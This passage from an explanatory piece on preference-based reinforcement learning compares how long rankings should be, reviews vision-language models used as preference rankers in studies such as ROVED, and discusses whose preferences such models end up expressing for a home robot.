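| Neighbouring pairs in the right order | 73% | 57% |

The long ranking takes about twice as many comparisons and yields about three times as many correct pairs, so longer rankings can still save time even after counting errors. But many of those pairs can be inferred from others, and much of the owner's extra effort goes into ordering adjacent runs, which the owner does only slightly better than chance. The model also doesn't account for fatigue or the difficulty of remembering 15 videos. Sorting the runs into four or five classes, much as participants did in Kharyal and colleagues' rating study, would avoid most of the wasted effort.

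Katkuri and colleagues tested different ranking lengths with a vision-language model as the ranker. The model compared images from three simulated robot-arm tasks, with 728 queries in each training run. The table shows final success rates, averaged over five seeds.

| Feedback | Drawer opening | Door closing | Button pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of 2 images | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Order of 3 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
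| Order of 4 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Order of 5 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| True reward | 86% | 100% | 88% |

No ranking length was best on every task, and the standard errors are as large as 20 points. Ranking five images showed the model two and a half times as many images as comparing pairs, with no consistent benefit. The test therefore gives no reason to expect longer rankings to help, even with a ranker that does not tire.

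### Vision-language models as rankers

A language model can answer thousands of queries, but its answers may be poor. Tu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, written coordinates of simulated arm movements. Its choices matched the scripted oracle's 58.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then asked about each pair in both orders and kept only the consistent answers, which raised the match to 64.8%. Some of the remaining disagreement may be reasonable, because the oracle also ranks pairs that people could not tell apart.

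GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models, but newer models can also depend on a favourable set-up. Katkuri and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna and had to choose the camera angles carefully and make the robot transparent so that it did not block the view. The models they tried struggled with scenes involving grasping.

ROVED, from Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, uses a cheap model for most pairs and a better ranker for the uncertain ones. The cheap model turns images and the written task into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. For each pair of segments, it prefers the one whose images match the text better. ROVED then checks how likely the current reward model considers that answer:

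- If the answer looks plausible, ROVED accepts it.
- If its probability is below one in a thousand, ROVED reverses it.
- Otherwise the pair counts as uncertain, and ROVED may send it to the oracle.

ROVED uses the oracle's answers to train both the reward model and the auxiliary model. On most of eight simulated robot-arm tasks, it matched PEBBLE with half as many oracle queries, and on drawer opening it needed 80% fewer. When the auxiliary model had already learned a related task, the reduction reached 90%, from 25,000 queries to 2,500. The policies started without demonstrations, so a pretrained policy might need far fewer queries.

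Ghosh and colleagues say the oracle can be a person or a large vision-language model, but they report no human labelling and do not identify the oracle in their main tests. In a separate test with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle, ROVED halved the number of queries. Gemini took about 5 seconds per answer, no faster than Christiano and colleagues' contractors.

With a human oracle, cutting queries by 80% would probably cut labeling time by less than 80%. ROVED has a model label the easy pairs and sends the uncertain ones to the oracle, and a person is likely to take longer on those and make more mistakes. Experiments with a scripted oracle would not measure either effect.

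### Whose preferences a model expresses

A scripted oracle's rankings reflect the preferences of whoever wrote the reward. A vision-language model's rankings depend on a written description and on how the model's training leads it to interpret that description. Katkuri and colleagues instructed the model to judge progress by how far the drawer, door or button had moved, so its rankings reflected the researchers' goal. A capable model may be able to apply a rule that the owner of the bowl robot can write down, such as "carry it at least 35 cm above the table". But if the owner can recognise a pleasant movement and not describe it, the model's rankings can only be a guess based on what people in general seem to like.

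ROVED could make such a mismatch hard to notice. A text like "put the bowl on the stove" doesn't specify the height of the path. If the vision-language model happens to rank low paths higher and the reward model learns the same ranking, ROVED will accept those rankings without asking the owner. Sending the owner a few randomly chosen pairs, including some that both models rank the same way, would reveal the problem.
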